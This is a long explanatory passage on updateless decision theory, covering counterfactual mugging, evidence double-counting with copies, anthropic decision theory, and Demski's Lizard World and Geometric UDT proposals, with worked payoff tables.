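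If an agent that refuses to pay Omega learned about the arrangement before the toss, it would spend up to $4,950 on a device that forced it to pay on tails. A UDT agent would spend nothing on the device because it would pay Omega anyway. LessWrong's reference page on UDT presents the theory as a remedy for dynamic inconsistency and gives the example of someone who sets an alarm and then keeps pressing the snooze button.

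The comparison with the alarm is inexact. In the standard economic model, the sleeper's preferences change because an extra ten minutes in bed seems more valuable when it is close. The agent that refuses Omega still has the same preferences about money and has only learned how the coin landed. People often abandon a plan when they learn something new, and we usually think this is sensible. Someone who rejects dynamic consistency, as DiGiovanni does, can therefore admit that the device would be worth buying before the toss and still refuse to pay after it.

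Everyday examples don't settle the matter either. In one from the comments, a lottery has two tickets left at $100 each, and one of them wins $10,000. You aren't home, so your neighbour Bob buys one for you and picks the loser. Most of those who answered thought you should repay him the $100. But you have a friendship with Bob to protect. The example also isn't a case of counterfactual mugging, because the story doesn't say that Bob would have kept a winning ticket if you were the sort of person who wouldn't repay him.

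A more serious difficulty is that the argument from the best policy may be circular. Paying does better on average only if the average includes the heads world, and the two sides disagree about whether that world still matters. Defenders reply that counting only the tails world assumes the opposite answer. They add that we study such problems to decide how to act in future, and that from this point of view both sides of the coin are still possible. This is a good reason to decide now on a policy of paying, but it doesn't help an agent that never thought about the question until Omega asked it for money.

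A symmetrical version of the mugging avoids the dispute about averages. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then gives the agent $10,000 if it predicts that the agent would have paid if the coin had landed the other way.

| Policy | Result on heads | Result on tails |
|---|---|---|
| Pay on both sides | $9,900 | $9,900 |
| Refuse on both sides | $0 | $0 |
| Pay only on heads | −$100 | $10,000 |
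| Pay only on tails | $10,000 | −$100 |

An agent that sees heads and takes its response to tails as given saves $100 by refusing to pay. It reasons the same way when it sees tails, so it gets nothing however the coin lands, while a UDT1.1 agent gets $9,900 either way. This comparison doesn't require averaging over a world that didn't happen, which is why some people who had doubted the original argument found this one convincing.

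However, the agent's $9,900 on heads depends on what it would have done on tails. An agent that refuses on heads but would have paid on tails gets $10,000, so an updating agent can still argue for refusing on heads. This is a prisoner's dilemma between two possible versions of one agent. Each does better by refusing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both pay than if both refuse. If the agent instead believed that its two responses had to match, it could pay for that reason alone, without being updateless. The example therefore shows that always ignoring the other outcome can leave an agent worse off whichever way the coin lands, but it doesn't prove that an agent should pay in Nesov's one-sided version.

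### The case against paying

An agent that pays Omega after the coin lands tails knows that it is giving up $100 and that nothing good will ever happen as a result. An agent that refuses ends up with $100 more. The community that produced UDT judges decision theories by whether they win, and Nesov observed, according to LessWrong's reference page on the puzzle, that this standard could itself favour refusing.

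In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz raises an objection of this kind to functional decision theory, a close relative of UDT that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed. An agent that follows this theory asks what would happen if the theory's own procedure recommended one act or another. In one of Schwarz's examples, someone threatens to reveal a secret that would ruin you unless you pay $1, and you will never be in such a situation again. Functional decision theory can advise you to refuse, because blackmailers tend to leave alone people they expect to refuse. Schwarz finds this advice insane, because you are already being blackmailed and can no longer avoid it.

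Schwarz's example depends on an extremely reliable blackmailer. Suppose the ruin would cost you $100,000, and the blackmailer always threatens people who would pay. If b is the probability that the blackmailer threatens someone who would refuse, a policy of paying costs $1 and a policy of refusing costs b × $100,000 on average. Refusing is better only if b is less than 1 in 100,000. A UDT agent would therefore pay a blackmailer who wrongly threatened even one in a thousand of the people who would refuse. When a commenter raised the same point about functional decision theory, Schwarz agreed that the answer depends on how reliable the blackmailer is, but pointed out that some possible blackmailers are reliable enough for his objection to apply.

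Schwarz also disputes the claim that such agents do better, because he thinks it depends on how we measure success. We could put two agents in the same situation and see which gets more from it. Among people already facing blackmail, those who pay do far better, and among agents that Omega has asked for money, those that refuse do better by $100. Or we could compare how the two kinds of agent do over their whole lives, including how often they get into trouble. Agents that pay Omega do better by this measure, and agents that refuse blackmail may too. Schwarz accepts that an engineer designing an agent would care about the second measure. But he prefers to ask which theory does better across a wide range of decision problems, however each problem came about, and he admits that he can't prove this test is the right one.

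Schwarz argues that even by the engineer's measure, the result depends on the environment. Someone might punish agents simply for following functional decision theory. A commenter replied that no theory can protect its followers from this, so it shouldn't count against any particular one. The reply is fair, but defenders then need to say which environments do count. Omega also treats agents differently according to how they would decide, though it responds only to what they would do on tails, not to the theory behind that choice. Schwarz doubts that anyone has separated the environments that count from those that don't without already favouring functional decision theory.

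Schwarz suggests another way to get the same benefits. If we want an agent that blackmailers leave alone, we can make it proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in. It can then refuse while following causal decision theory, because refusing leads to the outcome it prefers. McAllister's UDT agent is similar in that it pays Omega because it values acting rightly. But Schwarz would change what the agent wants only where this helps it in a world like ours, whereas UDT covers every problem in which the agent's choice affects other worlds.

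### Two replies

One reply, which an updating agent could accept, is that if Omega makes its prediction by simulating the agent, then an agent that sees tails might be the simulation. In that case, paying would earn the real agent $10,000 on heads. Let s be the probability that the agent is a simulation. Paying has an expected gain of $10,000 × s and an expected cost of $100 × (1 − s), so an agent that cares about its real counterpart should pay if s is more than about 0.01.

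A commenter similarly defended refusing blackmail by suggesting that the person under threat might be only hypothetical. Schwarz answered that he is sure he is real, and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical. Nesov's description seems to support Schwarz, because in it an honest Omega has told the agent that the coin really landed tails. Omega might also predict the agent by studying its code without running it. The argument gives some agents a reason to pay, but it changes the problem to one where the agent doesn't know whether the coin really landed tails.

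The other reply gives up the claim that paying is rational at the moment of choice and treats UDT as a way of keeping a commitment. Both sides agree that an agent should bind itself to pay if it can do so before the toss. The agent can't foresee every such problem, but it can make one general commitment to do whatever it would have been best to commit to. People can do something like this without a contract, as when they resolve to get up early and then do it even though they would rather stay in bed. An agent that has made the general commitment will pay Omega, refuse a sufficiently reliable blackmailer and pay the driver in town, and it can admit that each of these acts is against its interests at the time.

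Schwarz's objection then loses much of its force, because a commitment can have been wise to make even if keeping it now leaves the agent worse off. But the harm can be extreme. In a version of Will MacAskill's example Bomb, an agent must take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box means hours of cleaning. The left-hand box is empty unless a predictor, now dead, expected the agent to take the right-hand box on seeing a bomb in the left one. The predictor errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and the agent can see a bomb on the left. A policy of taking the left-hand box even then almost always avoids the cleaning, but kills the agent once in a trillion trillion cases. Unless death is more than a trillion trillion times as bad as the cleaning, the agent should have committed to the left-hand box, and it now has to take that box and die.

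This example's force depends largely on the error rate. If the agent's prior gave a weight of one in a million to worlds where the left-hand box contains a bomb whatever the agent would do, a policy of taking that box would kill it in about one case in a million. The agent should then take the right-hand box if death is more than a million times as bad as a few hours of cleaning, which most people would say it is. A UDT agent with a more cautious prior would therefore survive, but only if it had given those worlds enough weight in advance, because it can't come to trust the predictor less when it sees the bomb.

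The commitment reading also doesn't fully account for Nesov's original problem, in which the agent learns of the arrangement only after the coin has landed and may never have made a general commitment. Anyone who says the agent should act as if it had made one needs a reason other than the benefits of making commitments. Suppose a builder switches on a new agent after the toss, and the first thing the agent learns is that the coin landed tails. Heads has never been an open possibility for this agent, so it has never had a reason to commit to paying. Under UDT, it should still pay if its builder gave it a prior of 0.5 on heads.

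## Copies and correlated choices: why evidence must be counted only once

In counterfactual mugging, Omega's prediction lets the agent's choice affect the outcome in a world the agent doesn't observe. An agent's choice can also matter elsewhere without any prediction, if other agents reason in the same way. Those who see what the agent sees will do what it does, so an agent that cares about the overall result has to add up what all of them gain and lose. But the number of agents who make an observation in each world already reflects how likely that observation is there. An agent that conditions on the observation and then counts everyone who chooses alike uses the same evidence twice.

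### A calculator that is right 99 times in 100

Paul Christiano's calculator bet shows how large the error can be. An agent assigns a probability of 0.5 to the statement that some square number leaves a remainder of 139,926 when divided by 314,159. It consults a calculator that randomly gives the wrong answer 1% of the time, and the calculator displays "true". Intuitively, the agent should now be 99% confident in the statement and bet on it at odds of up to 99 to 1.

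Suppose the universe is so large that it contains N copies of the agent, each with its own calculator. The calculators err independently, but the statement has the same truth value for every copy. Each copy that sees "true" may take a bet that pays $1 if the statement is true and costs $1,000 if it is false. The agent cares about the copies' total winnings.

If the statement is true, 0.99N copies see "true", and betting earns them $0.99N altogether. If it is false, only 0.01N copies see "true", and betting costs them 0.01N × $1,000 = $10N.

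An agent that follows evidential decision theory expects every copy with the same display to choose as it does. If it has already conditioned on its own display, it gives the statement a probability of 0.99 and values the bet at

0.99 × $0.99N − 0.01 × $10N ≈ $0.88N,

so it accepts. A UDT agent keeps the prior weights of 0.5 and values the bet at

0.5 × $0.99N − 0.5 × $10N ≈ −$4.5N,

so it refuses. If we vary the size of the possible loss, the UDT agent accepts the bet up to a loss of $99, and the evidential agent accepts it up to a loss of $9,801.

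| How the agent values the bet | Odds from its probabilities | Odds from the number of bettors | Highest odds it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions, and counts only its own bet | 99 to 1 | 1 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| Keeps the prior, and counts every copy's bet | 1 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 99 to 1 |
| Conditions, and counts every copy's bet | 99 to 1 | 99 to 1 | 9,801 to 1 |

Odds of 9,801 to 1 correspond to a confidence of about 99.99%, which is far too high for a calculator that errs one time in a hundred. A copy that accepts the $1,000 bet whenever it sees "true" loses about $9 per bet on average. The agent therefore does badly by its own standard, which is the total, and each copy can also expect to lose money.

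The UDT agent needs only its influence to get the right answer. The total is the sum of the copies' bets, so we can measure influence one bet at a time, as we did with draws from the urn. What S returns for "true" determines 99% of the possible bets if the statement is true and 1% if it is false. The calculator's reliability enters the calculation only through these percentages. Multiplying them by the prior probability of 0.5 gives an influence of 0.495 if the statement is true and 0.005 if it is false, a ratio of 99 to 1.

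### When conditioning does no harm

An evidential agent with no copies can condition safely. There is only one calculator, and the possible worlds differ in what it displays. Conditioning removes the worlds where it displays "false" and leaves odds of 99 to 1, with one bettor in each remaining world. In this ordinary case, a UDT agent and a Bayesian agree. The calculator's reliability appears in the weights of the worlds when the world is small and in the number of copies when it is large, so an agent that uses both counts the same evidence twice.

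An agent with many copies can also avoid counting the evidence twice if it cares only about its own winnings, or about the average winnings of those who bet. The number of bettors then doesn't multiply the stakes, so the factor of 99 enters only once, through conditioning.

The error also disappears if the copies that see "false" bet against the statement on the same terms and the agent counts their bets too. Whether the statement is true or false, 99% of the copies then win $1 and 1% lose $1,000, for a total of about −$9N. Since the total is the same in both cases, the agent refuses the bet whatever probability it assigns to the statement, even if it has conditioned on its observation.

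A more general remedy is a weaker form of conditioning, in which the agent excludes only those worlds where nobody makes its exact observation and rescales the probabilities of the rest. In the large universe some copy sees "true" whether or not the statement is true, so the agent excludes nothing and keeps its probability of 0.5. It then counts the copies and gets 99 to 1. But this agent isn't updateless. In Nesov's mugging, if Omega predicts without running a copy of the agent, nobody in the heads world sees tails, so an agent that sees tails excludes the heads world and refuses to pay.

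One commenter thought the agent should take the $1,000 bet after all. The commenter argued that the agent's choice really does affect how many copies bet along with it, and that if the statement is true, none of the copies who saw "true" can lose. Both points are correct and are already included in the UDT calculation. They don't justify the extra factor, because the agent's posterior of 0.99 comes from the same difference in the number of copies.

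Another commenter pointed out that training could build the mistake into a learning system. Suppose identical copies learn by trial and error, and each receives the total winnings as its reward. When the statement is true, 0.99N copies each receive a reward of 0.99N for betting. When it is false, 0.01N copies each receive a penalty of 10N. Summed over the copies, the rewards outweigh the penalties by nearly ten to one, so the copies learn to bet even though betting loses money.

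### Ten people and a coin

An agent can go wrong in this way without large universes or copies, though Yudkowsky first described a case with copies. A digit of π determines whether 18 copies of an agent wake in green rooms and 2 in red, or the reverse. He asks the copies in green rooms to accept a deal that gives $1 to everyone in a green room and takes $3 from everyone in a red one. An agent that wakes in a green room and conditions on seeing green thinks it 90% likely that most rooms are green, so it values the deal at $5.60. Before waking, it would have valued the same deal at −$20.

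A forum participant called Psy-Kosh replied that twenty ordinary people drawing red and green marbles from a bucket would face the same problem. In a later, simpler version, ten people who want to raise money for charity wait in separate rooms while someone tosses a coin. On heads, one of them becomes a decider, and on tails, nine do. Each person learns whether they are a decider but not how many deciders there are. Each decider then answers "yes" or "no". If the deciders disagree, the charity gets nothing.

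| What every decider answers | Donation on heads (one decider) | Donation on tails (nine deciders) | Value before the toss | Value after conditioning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | $100 | $1,000 | $550 | $910 |
| No | $700 | $700 | $700 | $700 |

Beforehand, the group would agree to answer "no". But when someone learns that they are a decider, their probability of tails rises to 0.9 by Bayes' rule, because nine people in ten become deciders on tails and only one in ten on heads. "Yes" then seems to be worth 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910.

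The evidence is real, but it doesn't reduce the deciders' influence over the donation on heads. At least one decider exists however the coin lands, and we assume that all the deciders reason alike, so S's output for "you are a decider" determines the whole donation in both worlds. The agent has an influence of 0.5 over each, as it did before it learned anything. A UDT agent compares 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $1,000 = $550 with $700 and answers "no".

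*Solve Psy-Kosh's non-anthropic problem* explains the failure by counting who is right. If each person guesses the toss from their own status, nine of the ten guess correctly whichever way the coin lands. But on heads, the one person who is wrong is the only decider. So although each person's guess is right nine times in ten, a group that acts on its deciders' guesses gets the better payoff only half the time.

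A decider should still use the probability of 0.9 for some purposes. Suppose each decider may privately buy a ticket that pays $1 on tails, and the money goes to the common cause. At a price of c, nine deciders gain 1 − c each on tails and one loses c on heads, so the tickets are worth buying at any price below 90 cents. A UDT agent would pay 89 cents for a ticket and then answer "no", because each decider buys a separate ticket but all the deciders in a world determine a single donation.

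Yudkowsky reports a suggestion from the philosopher Nick Bostrom that could rescue conditioning, which is that agents might take credit only for their share of a joint decision. On tails a decider is responsible for a ninth of the donation, and on heads for all of it. "Yes" is then worth 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110, and "no" is worth 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140. These figures are a fifth of the original $550 and $700, so the decider again answers "no". The division by nine cancels the factor of nine that came from conditioning. Yudkowsky initially disliked the idea, and a UDT agent does not need this correction because it never introduces the factor.

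Much depends on the assumption that the deciders choose alike. If each decider treats the others' answers as fixed, the group can get stuck, like the two copies that each settled for $1. When the others would all say "yes", one decider's "no" would gain the charity $600 on heads, but on tails it would cause a disagreement and cost the charity $1,000. By the prior weights, that decider's "yes" is worth 0.45 × $1,000 − 0.05 × $600 = $420 more than a "no". Everyone therefore keeps saying "yes", and the charity gets $550 on average, even if nobody has made a mistake about probability.

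*SUDT*, which sets out the simple mathematics behind updateless solutions to such problems, argues that the deciders' problem is a type of counterfactual mugging. Nobody in the deciders' problem predicts or simulates anyone, but the other people play the same role as Omega's prediction in the mugging. If the coin lands heads, one of the people, Ann, probably isn't a decider, yet the donation still depends on what she would have said as one, because the actual decider reasons as she does.

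### Whose calculator to trust

Nesov's puzzle of counterfactual calculation is about how widely an agent may apply a piece of evidence. An agent taking a test must say whether the value of a formula Q, too complicated to work out by hand, is even. Even and odd seem equally likely at first. The agent types Q into a calculator that is right 99% of the time, sees "even", and writes "even" on the test sheet. Omega then appears and asks what to write on the agent's sheet in the worlds where the calculator, on this same occasion, displayed "odd". Omega will ignore whatever the agent itself writes in those worlds.

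A tempting argument for telling Omega to write "even" is that Q has the same value in every possible world, and the agent is now 99% sure that this value is even. If it is even, the calculators that displayed "odd" were wrong, and the agent can correct the errors.

We can see how this works as a policy by imagining 100 equally weighted worlds, in 99 of which the calculator is right. If Q is even, 99 displays read "even" and one reads "odd". If Q is odd, these numbers are reversed.

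| What the agent tells Omega after seeing "even" | Correct sheets if Q is even | Correct sheets if Q is odd | Average by prior weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write "even" where the display read "odd" | 100 | 0 | 50 |
| Write "odd" where the display read "odd" | 99 | 99 | 99 |

The updateless answer is "odd". Telling Omega to write "even" corrects one sheet if Q is even but ruins 99 if Q is odd. The "even" display is evidence only for the sheets in worlds where it appeared, so the agent should follow the "odd" display on the others.

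A critic in the discussion argued that the choice made no difference. Once the agent has seen "even", there is a 99% chance that its instruction affects one sheet in a hundred and a 1% chance that it affects 99. On average, writing "even" therefore gains 0.99 × 1 correct sheets and loses 0.01 × 99, for a net change of zero. Nesov replied that these conditional probabilities were accurate but the wrong ones to use for a choice that affects worlds where the display read "odd".

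The critic then offered an updateless version of the argument, in which Omega visits one of the 100 worlds at random and the agent's policy is to copy whatever display it finds there onto the sheets that disagree. With probability 0.99, Omega visits a world with a correct display and every sheet ends up right; otherwise every sheet ends up wrong. The policy averages 99 correct sheets, the same as leaving each sheet alone. This calculation is also correct, but it doesn't apply to Nesov's puzzle, where Omega comes only when the display reads "even". There, a policy of overruling the other display always puts "even" on every sheet, whatever Q is.

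The critic also had a better objection, that Nesov had built the observation "even" into the problem and then failed to update on it. The critic used an example to show how this can go wrong. An urn is equally likely to hold 90% red balls or 90% blue ones. An agent has drawn a red ball and put it back, and may now draw again, winning 1 for the same colour and losing 2 for a different one. If we treat "the first ball was red" as a fixed part of the problem but still give each urn a weight of 0.5, the second draw seems to be worth −0.5, but its expected value given the red ball is 0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 2 = 0.46.

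UDT avoids this mistake as it did with the green sign. After a red first ball, the agent's choice has an influence of 0.45 over worlds with the red urn and 0.05 over worlds with the blue one. Drawing again contributes 0.45 × 0.7 − 0.05 × 1.7 = 0.23, so the agent draws. The critic's warning is sound, because anyone who writes an observation into a problem has to adjust the list of worlds to match. But the table for Nesov's puzzle already includes the worlds with each display, so the warning doesn't change the answer "odd".

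The participants also disagreed about what counts as an observation. Nesov chose a mathematical question to contrast reading an answer from a display with knowing it by proof. Another participant doubted that the two differ in kind, since someone who adds 2 and 2 mentally also relies on an imperfect calculator, the brain. On this view, that person should want a counterfactual self who got a different answer to write that answer down. Nesov partly agreed, but replied that an agent must use some reasoning procedure even to think about its own unreliability. He didn't see how to reconcile the two points, and logical updatelessness faces the same difficulty.

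### Decisions in place of anthropic probabilities

Puzzles with copies belong to anthropic reasoning, which concerns what people can infer from their own existence or their place among other observers. The standard example is Sleeping Beauty. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what probability should she assign to tails?

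In the Sleeping Beauty problem, "halfers" give tails a probability of 1/2, because Beauty knew she would wake up whatever happened. "Thirders" give it 2/3, because two of the three possible awakenings follow tails. Armstrong (2017) argues in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* that probability is the wrong tool here. Long-run frequencies can't settle the question, since tails comes up in half of the experiments but precedes two thirds of the awakenings. Betting arguments can't settle it either unless we know how much Beauty cares about what happens at her other awakenings.

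Armstrong therefore asks what she should do if, at each awakening, someone offers her a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she wants to maximise her total winnings, a policy of paying £x is worth 0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5 × x, which is positive when x is below 2/3. If she treats the two awakenings on tails as separate people and cares about their average winnings, the policy is worth 0.5 × (1 − x) − 0.5 × x, so she should pay up to £0.50. Both calculations use the coin's ordinary probability of 1/2, so the prices differ only because her goals differ.

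Double counting is possible here too, as we can see by working out the highest price under each combination of a probability for tails and a way of counting purchases.

| Probability of tails on waking | Counts only the present purchase | Counts both purchases on tails |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | £0.50 | £0.67 |
| 2/3 | £0.67 | £0.80 |

For someone who wants the largest total, the correct maximum price is £0.67. Two of the four combinations produce it: the causal thirder accounts for the extra awakening in her probability, and the evidential halfer accounts for it by counting both purchases. As Armstrong observes, these two kinds of agent generally make the same decisions, so nobody could tell from Beauty's choices alone which probability she held. An evidential thirder would pay up to £0.80 because she counts the extra awakening twice, once in her probability and again by counting both purchases.

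Armstrong calls his general method anthropic decision theory (ADT) and describes it as the anthropic version of UDT. It extends to non-identical agents through "linkings", which restrict the decisions that two agents can jointly reach. A linking is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. "We will both decide alike" is self-confirming for two identical agents in a prisoner's dilemma, because both reason from it to cooperation. "We will decide differently" is not, because both would respond to it in the same way. An ADT agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, then maximises expected utility using the ordinary probabilities of the worlds. If agents would disagree about how to share the gains, the theory also needs a rule for dividing them, a problem Armstrong leaves aside.

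The method makes one notorious conclusion of anthropic reasoning less strange. In an example from Bostrom, physicists don't know whether the universe contains a trillion observers or a trillion trillion trillion. A "presumptuous philosopher", who reasons like a thirder, is almost certain that the larger number is right and will bet on it against strong experimental evidence. Armstrong's analysis places one such philosopher in the small universe and a trillion trillion in the large one. A selfish philosopher should bet at even odds. One who cares about everyone's total winnings should accept odds of a trillion trillion to one, because a trillion trillion philosophers win the bet if the universe is large. The second bet is still extreme, but the philosopher can make it without claiming special insight into the size of the universe.

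Dai had already remarked that UDT turns anthropic problems into ethical ones. Critics think this avoids the question. *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* (evidential decision theory) holds that rules like the thirder's have their own justification as rules for belief. According to the post, there is no reason to fit beliefs to a decision theory, though someone could reject those rules on other grounds. If thirders who reason evidentially bet badly, the fault may lie in how they make decisions rather than in their beliefs.

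A comment under *In defense of anthropically updating EDT* replies that agents who update would have reason to make themselves updateless. An agent should do this now if it expects its future self to act against its present preferences but also to be better at working out good policies. Most later agents would then descend from agents that had made themselves updateless. This may be a good forecast of how agents will choose, but it does not settle what an agent should expect to see.

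Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin 100 times and doubles the number of copies of you after every tails, and each copy remembers all the tosses. By the prior weights, you should expect a history with about 50 tails. But if we count every copy in every possible history, weighted by the history's probability, most of them remember about 67. Before entering the experiment, you may reasonably ask which number to expect. You can use ADT to work out how to bet on it, once you have decided how much you care about each of your copies.

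## Broad priors and learning: when the agent stops behaving as if it had updated

In each example so far, the prior contained only the worlds described in the example, with the correct weights. A real agent isn't given such a prior. It has to find out what kind of situation it is in, so its prior must cover many situations it will never meet. In some of them, what happens may depend on what the agent would do in a different situation.

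### One odd world at the button

Suppose the button agent's prior includes one more world, with a weight of 0.001, and the four ordinary kinds of world share the remaining 0.999 in their old proportions. The new world has no button. In it, the agent sees a blue light, and a stranger who can predict its behaviour pays it R if it would leave the button alone on seeing a green sign.

Pressing on green now contributes 0.999 × 3.9 − 0.001 × R, which is negative once R exceeds about 3,900. If R is 10,000, the contribution is about −6.1, so the UDT agent does not press the button.

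A Bayesian agent that sees a green light immediately rules out the odd world, where it would have seen a blue light. It values pressing at 7.8 and presses, however large R is.

More evidence doesn't help the UDT agent. Even with perfect information, the button is worth only 5 by the prior weights, so a stranger who paid more than about 5,000 for never pressing would outweigh anything the agent could learn from signs. A smaller payment is enough if it depends on a single input. Pressing after ten green signs in a row contributes about 1.74, so a stranger would need to offer only about 1,750 for not pressing on exactly that sequence.

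Limiting the size of utilities gives some protection. If nothing could be worth more than 10, the odd world would need a weight of about 0.28 to stop the agent from pressing after one green sign. But a long and varied history has a tiny prior weight, so even a small reward in another world could determine what the agent does after that history.

We could remove the problem by leaving such worlds out of the prior, as the earlier examples did, but an agent can't learn that it is in a world its prior excludes. A common choice for an agent that must be able to learn almost anything is the Solomonoff prior, which gives some weight to every world a computer program could generate, including worlds with strange rewards.

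### Lizard World

Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* centres on this conflict. People who claim that UDT pays Omega usually take the prior from the description of the problem. Demski thinks it more realistic to imagine an agent that has lived for some time and has good evidence that it now faces Omega's offer. The claim that UDT pays then also requires assuming that nothing else in the agent's prior would change its answer.

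His counterexample is a prior that gives Lizard World a weight of one half. The lizards there value updating for its own sake and reward an agent whose policy matches what an updating agent would do. They make an exception for their own offer, which is a kind of counterfactual mugging.

Suppose the other half of the prior is Earth, where the agent is certain to meet Omega. Paying Omega adds 0.5 × $4,950 = $2,475 to the agent's expected value, but subtracts half of whatever the lizards would have given it. If the lizards' reward is worth more than $4,950, a UDT agent on Earth refuses to pay.

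The lizards wouldn't stop the agent from pressing the button on green, because an updating agent presses it too. They interfere with exactly the choices where UDT and conditioning differ, while the stranger with the blue light interferes with an ordinary choice where the two had agreed. Demski's conclusion that an agent with a broad prior may spend its life obeying arbitrary demands from beings it will never meet covers both cases.

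A commenter replied that this would happen only if the prior favoured one direction, since for every world that rewards an act there might be another that punishes it. If a second stranger paid R for pressing on green, and his world had a weight of 0.0009, the two payments would nearly cancel, and R would have to exceed about 39,000 to change the agent's choice. Demski admitted that he had overstated his case but still thought it unlikely that everything would cancel. He expected that in many situations remote possibilities would sway such an agent more than what it knew about its own world.

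### The same coin every week

The essay also describes a version of counterfactual mugging that never ends. Omega asks for $100, the agent pays, and Omega returns every week with the same request about the same coin toss. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have paid the agent $10,000 in every week in which it predicted that the agent would pay on tails.

Weighted by the prior, each payment is worth $4,950, as in the original problem. Demski assumes the agent values every dollar equally and discounts the future, so that the total stays finite. A UDT agent therefore pays every week. After 100 weeks it has given away $10,000, and it has known since the first week that the coin landed tails.

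Demski expects many readers to become uneasy as the weeks pass. For those who don't, he replaces the coin with a binary digit of π. An agent that keeps paying forever then gives up money for the sake of a world that contradicts arithmetic.

Several commenters didn't share his unease. One pointed out that the agent learns nothing relevant between visits, so the repeated offer resembles a single offer with larger stakes. Another would pay every time in the coin version but never in the digit version. Demski later agreed that the example convinces only people who already have the intuition, and that Lizard World is the better argument. The repeated mugging is still a useful test because it separates agents that eventually accept a fact from agents that never do.

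### Two conditions on learning

Let P0 be the agent's prior, and let Pn be P0 conditioned on everything the agent has observed up to step n. Under Demski's definition of learning-UDT, for every n there is a time t_n after which all the agent's decisions maximise expected utility according to Pn.

This is a strong requirement because it applies to every n at once. For n = 0, the agent must eventually follow ordinary UDT. For larger n, it must eventually choose as UDT would if it had started from better-informed beliefs. The same decisions must meet all these conditions, so UDT must eventually recommend the same acts whether it starts from P0, P1, P2 or any later Pn.

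No agent can meet the condition in the repeated mugging, because it should pay every week according to P0 but never pay according to P1, which already includes the fact that the coin landed tails. Learning-UDT is therefore possible only if the prior limits how long one world can depend on what the agent does in another. Demski leaves open whether a prior with this limit could still be rich enough to learn from.

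A second condition, eventual learning, does not require the agent to keep following P0. At each time t, the agent follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) never decreases and grows without limit. The agent therefore eventually conditions on every observation, though possibly after a delay.

Suppose f(t) is t/10 rounded down, with one step per week, and the agent learns of Omega's coin in week 1. For the first nine weeks it uses P0 and pays each week, losing $900 in total. In week 10 it switches to P1, gives heads a weight of zero, and stops paying. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, the same agent would always pay, because its working prior would never include the latest toss.

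The function f is a free choice. With f(t) = t, the agent conditions on each observation immediately and refuses to pay Omega from the start. Demski wants the agent to learn more slowly, so that it learns to pay if it meets Omega with many independent coins. He says he doesn't necessarily endorse eventual learning as a requirement of rationality, but he uses it to show that UDT can fail to learn in a way that looks like a defect.

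A delay also doesn't help with a choice that comes up only once. An agent that sees the green sign today but won't condition on it for another nine weeks still doesn't press the button, because of the stranger.

### Whether the fault lies in the prior

Dai doubted that learning was the real issue. An ordinary Bayesian might believe that a god who never intervenes on earth will reward people after death for not eating apples. The Bayesian would then avoid apples for life, and no observation would correct this. We usually blame such a mistake on an unreasonable prior, and Dai saw no difference in principle between that case and a UDT agent that obeys a distant god. He thought that working out which priors are reasonable was a task for philosophy. He also had no objection to paying Omega every week.

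Demski accepted that an updating agent can have this problem, but thought it was much worse for UDT. An updating agent only has to worry about gods whose worlds look exactly like its own. Once it sees a green light, it can ignore any god whose world has a blue one. A UDT agent also has to worry about gods in worlds where it would have seen something different. Good priors would help both agents, as Dai suggested, but the UDT agent's prior has to be good across far more possible worlds.

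In the essay's closing dialogue, the imaginary critic insists that an agent must trust its own prior. Demski replies that people don't know exactly what their prior is and are still working out what it should be. Suppose two candidates remain, P1 and P2, and acting on an equal mixture of them would be a disaster if P1 is the right one. If a more capable reasoner could discover which is right, we would want it to find out and use the answer. Demski concludes that an agent should be open to revising its prior as it learns which prior it ought to endorse.

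This idea goes back to a 2023 post by Nicolas Macé, Jesse Clifton and a co-author, who called it open-minded updatelessness. LessWrong's reference page, *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, describes it as an attempt to allow some changes in probabilities without fully updating on evidence. A contributor to the original work explained that it allowed the agent two kinds of revision: adding possibilities it had never thought of, and reflecting on the principles it had used to set its prior. Eventual learning differs from both because the agent conditions on ordinary facts such as a coin toss.

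cousin_it questioned whether the example with P1 and P2 calls for any change to UDT. He imagined two envelopes, one containing $100 and the other costing whoever opens it $10,000, with a long calculation that reveals which is which. A UDT agent that has time for the calculation does it and opens the right envelope. If it has no time, it opens neither. Its policy already says what to do with the answer, so its prior can stay as it was.

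### Hypotheses that care about each other's worlds

Demski answers the envelopes by saying that some hypotheses are less cooperative. He explains this fully in *Geometric UDT* (2025), with the example of an AI that has to learn what people value. The AI's prior gives equal weight to people valuing puppies and people valuing rainbows, and it will soon be able to tell which is true. Filling the universe with rainbows is worth 100 if people value rainbows. Filling it with puppies, which are harder to make, is worth 90 if people value puppies.

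If each hypothesis concerns only the world where it is true, UDT sensibly finds out what people value and makes it. But someone who values puppies might also want puppies to exist in the world where people value rainbows, much as the agent that valued a song cared about its survival in other worlds. Demski calls hypotheses that extend to other worlds in this way "nosy neighbours", and he assumes that each one weights both worlds equally.

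| Policy | Expected utility if each hypothesis cares only about its own world | Expected utility if each cares about both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make whatever people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make whatever people don't value | 0 | 95 |

In the last column, UDT always makes rainbows. If people turn out to value puppies, the AI will know this and make rainbows anyway.

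Demski proposes to treat the hypotheses as parties to a negotiation. If they can't agree, the agent does what an updating agent would do. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains over this fallback, which is known as the Nash bargaining solution. Under every hypothesis, the chosen policy does at least as well as updating would.

In the puppy example, the fallback gives the puppy hypothesis 90 and the rainbow hypothesis 100. Any extra puppies would mean fewer rainbows, so no policy improves on the fallback for both hypotheses, and the AI keeps making what people value. An agent that maximised expected utility would accept this policy if it gave puppies a weight of 10/19 instead of one half. Demski calls such adjusted weights a "fair" prior, as opposed to the "honest" prior, which expresses what the agent believes.

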